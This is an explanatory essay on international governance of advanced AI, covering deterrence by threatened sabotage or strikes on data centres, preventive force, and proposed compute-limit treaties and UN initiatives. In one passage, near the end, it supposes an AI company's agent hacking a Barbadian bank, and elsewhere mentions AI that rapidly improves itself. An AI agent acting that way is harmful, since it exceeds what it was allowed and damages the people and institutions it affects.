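### Deterrence without a treaty

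Some strategists think the threat of attack would restrain AI projects even if no treaty permitted an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state would hold back from pursuing superintelligence alone because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

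The rivals would start with espionage and move up a ladder:

1. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the model turns out worse than expected.
2. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants.
3. Missile or air strikes on data centres.
4. Threats against targets unrelated to AI, or wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes are probably unnecessary because large data centres are easy to sabotage. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff from turning into war, they want rivals to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also mention joint off-switches, which would avoid most of the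 legal problems because states would specifically consent to them.

They reject a voluntary halt to AI development because, they argue, states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. This claim is too strong, since the Montreal Protocol succeeded with trade restrictions and financial aid, but it is more plausible for a technology that governments expect to give them a decisive military lead.

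*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds a similar regime plausible as a default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and was able to sabotage them. The paper cites as parallels the cyberattacks on Iran, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, North Korea built its weapons anyway, and Iran replaced its centrifuges.

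The standoff might also weaken as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, point out that AI-assisted monitoring could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only remaining threat, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

Another weakness of this kind of deterrence is that each rival, rather than an institution, judges whether a project is too dangerous, so the most fearful government sets the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect an attack if "any" rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. The earlier example of ten suspicious states showed how even a small chance of error in each government adds up. The Charter prohibits threatening unlawful force as well as using it, so threatening these strikes would have no better legal basis than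 carrying them out.

### Making the users of force answer for it

Buchanan and Keohane tried to put an institution back in charge. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, define preventive force as military action against harm that is "neither presently occurring nor imminent", and argue that only a fair system of rules and accountability can justify it. Their procedure has these steps:

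1. A state that wants to act first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees to an impartial evaluation after the action.
3. If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with accountability rules of its own.
4. Evaluators later judge whether each side's statements were accurate, and whether its conduct was proportionate.
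5. Depending on the findings, either the states that attacked or those that opposed the attack face sanctions.

The last step is unusual because it would discourage obstruction as well as aggression. A permanent member that vetoed action to protect an ally would have to defend the veto later. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes the underlying claim that preventive force can be justified in some circumstances. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of a democratic coalition, at least for humanitarian intervention. They feared that China and Russia would treat it as a hostile alliance, which could damage cooperation on other matters.

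Under their proposal, Israel in 1981 and the United States in 2026 would have had to present evidence before acting. Article XII is much less demanding. An appeal to the Security Council is only one of the steps it suggests taking first, and the reviewers would come from the states most able to carry out an attack.

AI would make the evaluation difficult. Investigators might establish from surviving records that the training run exceeded the limit, but not whether the finished model would have killed anyone. If states blocked an attack and extinction followed, nobody would be left to sanction them. The evaluation could still lead to penalties for false statements about the evidence, which would be useful given the false claims made before the Iraq war.

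### A last resort against extinction

A complete ban on force is hard to accept if the alternative is that everyone dies. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of force must deter even governments that wrongly believe superintelligence will benefit them, since sanctions may not. Even the International Court of Justice could not say in 1996 whether using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful if a state's survival was at stake. But it was considering self-defence, not an attack on a state that had used no force.

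A rough calculation shows why the argument is both appealing and dangerous. Suppose a strike kills 200 people and may start a wider war. It reduces expected deaths only if it lowers the chance of human extinction (8 billion deaths) by more than the figure in the last row.

| Invented numbers | Small state | Permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wider war | 1% | 5% |
| Deaths in that war | 100,000 | 1 billion |
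| Expected deaths from striking | 1,200 | 50 million |
| Reduction in extinction risk needed | 0.000015% | 0.6% |

To estimate the actual reduction, one multiplies the chance that the site is breaching the limit, the chance that the run would cause extinction, and the chance that a strike would prevent the disaster instead of postponing it. If these chances are 60, 10 and 30 percent, the reduction is 1.8 percentage points, which would favour a strike even on the permanent member. If they are 27, 1 and 20 percent, the reduction is about 0.05 percentage points, which would not justify striking the permanent member but is still thousands of times the small state's threshold.

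The threshold for the small state is so low that almost any suspicion would meet it, which is a reason to distrust the calculation as a rule for governments. It leaves out the possibility that another government will use the same reasoning on weaker evidence, and that projects will continue in secret after the first attack. If a strike made secret projects much more common, it could increase the risk of extinction.

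A government could also use the argument as a pretext for attacking a rival, since many large data centres serve a country's economy or army. Any of them might be training something dangerous, and the attack would destroy much of the evidence. An honest government would have a reason to publish what it knew before attacking and let rivals' experts check it, unless secrecy was essential to stopping the training run.

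### Force in the two versions

In version A, the Security Council could lawfully authorise a strike on the small state's data centre if it considered other measures inadequate. The attackers would still have to spare civilians as far as they could. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that where data centres are placed in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. If the country's hospitals and banks also relied on the building, destroying it might be disproportionate, but cutting power only to the training cluster might not be.

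Thirty days into the run, with about a quarter of the permitted computation done, a strike could prevent the model from ever existing, but there would be little evidence that it was dangerous. By day 110, tests of the unfinished model might show what it could do, but the developer could already have copied its weights to another site. In that case, bombing the chips would slow further training without removing the model.

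A strike on the small state without authorisation would be illegal. Its supporters could hope to be judged as NATO was over Kosovo, and their chances would be better if many states outside their alliance had examined the evidence and agreed. They should also offer to pay for the damage if the evidence proved false. Temporary sabotage of the run would be easier to defend than bombing, because it could allow time for an inspection and do little harm if the suspicion was wrong.

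In version B, the host has nuclear weapons and would veto authorisation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither cyberattacks nor strikes are certain to end a programme. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

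Early sabotage would therefore be the most likely form of attack on a permanent member, and only another major power could carry out much of it. The host might not know who was responsible, or might mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against the wrong country. A direct line between the two governments, and an agreement not to interfere with systems that control nuclear weapons, would reduce that danger even if they agreed on nothing else about AI.

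## Who would decide under the proposed AI agreements

Any treaty that limits AI training has to settle who decides when a training run is too dangerous. One proposal would leave that decision to the United States and China, the two governments best placed to sabotage each other's projects. Other proposals would rely on a network of technical institutes or an agency with many member states. By December 2026, governments had given none of these bodies the power to stop a training run.

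### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which permits attacks on AI projects, would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is a thousandth of the one in the test case, and the host's 100,000 chips would reach it in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues note that training two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times the draft's limit.

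Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer's government would report the code, data and planned computation beforehand, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. To slow cheating, the draft bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Even at full speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

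An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The two countries would appoint the head of a technical body, set and fund its budget, and approve inspections of suspicious sites. New decisions would need both countries' votes, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Any amendment the two agreed on would bind every party. The other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

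The limits have to be adjustable because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP could achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

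The draft would deny AI chips to states that did not join. It would also presume that anyone training above the limit without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so the host in the test case could not clear itself by explaining that it only wanted a better medical model. Sanctions would normally come next, with force as the last resort.

### Institutes and agencies

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional treaty that would allow large training runs under supervision. For runs above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test advanced models, could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable.

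The paper's review of earlier proposals found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Evaluations also cannot yet certify a system as safe, according to Britain's institute. A model that fails a biology test probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Much would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. The network could pause almost any large run if developers had to prove safety, but it might rarely act in time if it had to prove danger itself.

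The paper listed institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If the network included only those institutes, it would leave out China and all of Africa and Latin America. Many of the institutes' staff also work for governments, so an American official would need unusual independence to pause an American company's project.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, had already discussed a world agency that would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper drew on bodies such as the IAEA and ICAO, whose governing boards have 35 and 36 members. An agency with a board of that size would spread control more widely than a council of two, but it would probably take longer to decide.

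China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a different purpose. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Its stated aims were to coordinate rules and help developing countries build and use AI. The proposal contained no compute limit or penalties. That may make it easier for states to join, but the organization would do little about the host's training run.

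| Design | Who decides | Whom it would bind | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | The United States and China, by agreement | All parties, including by later amendments | No AI chips, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Conditional treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | Parties, for runs above the threshold | No duty under the treaty, so members would need trade or other pressure |
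| Agency on the nuclear or aviation model | A board of member states | Members, as far as its treaty provides | No duty, but possible loss of trade or recognition |
| China's organisation, as proposed in 2025 | Member states, with voting rules still to be settled | Members, if its charter creates duties | Loss of whatever help it offers |

### What governments have accepted

Governments have so far agreed to much less than the proposed agreements would require. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel assesses research without prescribing policy. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

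The panel warned in its preliminary report in July that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The Dialogue opened in Geneva the same day. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). No state has to follow the conclusions of the panel or the Dialogue.

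At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to go further and develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. But the call is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the deadline.

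Political interest has grown. During the General Assembly's main week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures that week, The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports. Neither the United States nor China joined them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

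Those two were also missing from the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta are not on the list. More signatures followed, and President Emmanuel Macron said two weeks later that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed.

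Unlike most treaties, the Paris Call addresses companies directly. Developers that signed it promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. A future agency would need such mechanisms, but the declaration does not give any outsider the right to order a shutdown. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help.

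The Paris Call is a political declaration with no penalties for breaking it. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Macron wants governments to make acceptance of its principles a condition of market access. That would give the declaration some force, but companies would then be consenting under pressure.

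The United States and China have meanwhile dealt directly with each other. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that their September 2026 summit led to a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

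US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Governments can bind themselves orally if they intend to, but one side's summary of a private conversation is poor evidence that both intended to be bound.

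None of these arrangements legally requires a government to limit training. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI can bind the states that ratify it, but it sets no compute limit either.

### Why two governments might be enough

A council of the United States and China would include the governments that matter most to a compute limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These rough guesses suggest that the two countries could gain valuable time before every other country joined.

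Two governments that agree could also change a limit within days, while a conference of 190 states might take much longer. The costs of restraint would fall heavily on their own companies too, which would make the agreement look less like a plan to hold back poor countries. They could also offer other states access to chips and security guarantees in return for joining.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, including a promise by all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal.

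But the precedent better supports a treaty that two rivals start than one they control. Scher and colleagues write that their Council emulates the Non-Proliferation Treaty's "Board of Governors". That board belongs to the IAEA, and many of the states on it have no nuclear weapons.

### What everyone else would give up

Under the draft, the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, could change the duties of some 190 other countries without those countries' votes. A state that joined would give general consent in advance, as parties to the Montreal Protocol do, but its consent would cover far more. The protocol's parties vote on tighter limits for listed chemicals, whereas the two governments could rewrite any article of the draft, including those on their own powers.

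A party that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad or make them unusable. For South Korea, which has a large chip industry, this could cost far more than staying under a rule it had come to oppose. Its continued membership would then be weak evidence that it still agreed.

Each of the two powers could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because the Council would approve inspections only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state has no vote on whether a challenge inspection goes ahead.

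Scher and colleagues rely on the rivalry between the United States and China to make up for this. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, and each government would also run its own monitoring programme. Either country's inspectors could refuse to approve a training run in the other. This arrangement is a real check as long as the two governments distrust each other.

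Rivalry between Washington and Beijing would offer no protection if they made a deal. The technical body could authorise activities above the compute limit if its head, whom the Council appoints and can dismiss, considered them safe. The two governments could therefore agree on a joint project while forbidding everyone else's. Rivalry would also offer no protection if relations collapsed. After a sudden advance in algorithms, either government could let an emergency reduction in the compute limit expire by withholding its vote.

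If the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, the Council could meet the necessity test. It would do badly on fair say and reviewability, and the agreement would have no end date. The same compute limit would formally apply to everyone, but other countries could not make the two powers obey it.

### Ways to repair the council

The other regions could have seats. Suppose the Council had nine members, seven of them elected by the other parties, and five votes could approve an inspection. Suppose each member also had an independent 80 percent chance of correctly judging whether a suspicion justified an inspection.

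| Council and target (invented numbers) | Approves a justified inspection | Approves an unjustified one |
|---|---|---|
| Two members must agree, target is another state | 64% | 4% |
| Two members must agree, target is one of them and refuses | 0% | 0% |
| Five of nine must agree, target is another state | 98% | 2% |
| Five of eight must agree, accused member has no vote | 94% | 1% |

On these assumptions, the larger council would approve more of the justified inspections and fewer of the mistaken ones. The advantage shrinks if the elected members vote as their patrons tell them, because seven governments voting in two blocs add only about two independent opinions. A larger council also has more people who could leak secret evidence.

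The United States and China might still insist on a veto. They could keep one over raising the compute limit, where a deadlock would leave the existing limit in place, but give it up for inspections. An emergency reduction in the limit could stay in force unless a majority rejected it, instead of lapsing unless both powers approved it. Such a rule would need quick review, since it would give the head of the technical body considerable power.

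Benefit sharing would make the bargain fairer for countries without an AI industry. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. A treaty could guarantee each region a fixed amount of computing time for permitted uses. Without a guarantee, the two powers could use access to reward friendly governments and punish critics. But computing time would not give these countries a say in where the limit is set.

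An independent court or tribunal could review the Council's decisions. Under the draft, a party accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If this did not resolve the complaint, the Council would decide. A complaint that the United States had misused force would therefore go to a body on which the United States has a veto. A treaty clause could instead send disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction states would accept by joining the treaty. A small panel of judges with technical advisers could have two weeks to confirm or lift urgent orders.

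Great powers have often resisted such clauses, and governments would worry about showing intelligence reports to judges. The rule from the Kadi case, that judges can weigh evidence kept secret from the accused, would partly solve the second problem.

The last remedy is an expiry date for the Council's special powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty first ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its parties had to decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make it permanent in return for new promises on disarmament, but they could then no longer threaten to let it lapse. Many of them think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain.

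The two powers' special position under a compute agreement could expire after, for example, six years unless two thirds of the parties renewed it. The compute limit and the inspections should then continue under a body that all the parties elect. If they expired too, small states could remove an unfair council only by also giving up their protection against dangerous training runs.

### Who would oppose these designs, and why

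The United States rejects global governance of AI and prefers to leave much to companies. In September 2026 President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets through inspections. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely would have little reason to accept these drawbacks. It may also fear that its own companies would obey the limit while a rival cheated.

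These objections are serious, but they apply to some designs more than others. The United States has already agreed to an incident channel with China, so it doesn't reject every AI agreement. It might accept a two-member council more readily than a UN agency, because it could veto any council decision it disliked.

Small states would object for the opposite reason. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that they often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model's access in an emergency. allAfrica also reports that Guterres thinks the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there.

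A power to cut off a model is attractive because Barbados could use it without winning a vote. It would help against a faulty service sold to local banks, but to stop a dangerous project in another country, Barbados would still need the cooperation of the governments that host the largest projects. Equal votes at the UN are also an imperfect way to give countries a voice, because a country of 300,000 people would count as much as India.

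Some advocates of stricter limits think such debates move too slowly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Scher and colleagues would probably also find the conditional treaty too weak, because they argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. They want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, since governments would otherwise also have to control every use of the finished model.

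Their argument is a good reason to start with whichever governments are ready, but a weaker reason to exclude the others later. Their plan begins with joint declarations by the United States and China, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only later sets binding limits. Other regions could receive seats during that process without delaying the first steps.

Critics also worry that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that a race could give far more power to the few people who controlled a superintelligence. Their argument is reasonable if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but the conditional treaty might reduce the same danger with less monitoring of researchers.

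Goldsmith and Posner (2005), in *The Limits of International Law*, argue that states follow international law when it serves their interests and that the law itself has little influence on what they do. If they are right, a compute agreement would last only while the United States and China each preferred mutual restraint to racing. A treaty could still help by making cheating easier to detect, which matters if each country would hold back as long as the other did.

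Some statistical evidence supports these doubts. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They found that trade and finance treaties were the main exceptions, and that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to improve results. These findings are discouraging for voluntary declarations like the Paris Call, but they are weaker evidence against a treaty with inspections and automatic trade penalties, since many of the reviewed treaties had little enforcement.

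Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the small host in version A would have no vote on the limit, even if it joined. If the Council had regional seats, the host could help elect a member, which might make joining more acceptable. If the permanent member hosting the run in version B were Britain, France or Russia, it would probably demand a seat on the Council, whose membership Scher and colleagues leave to negotiation. If the host were the United States or China, there would be no two-power council until it agreed to join.
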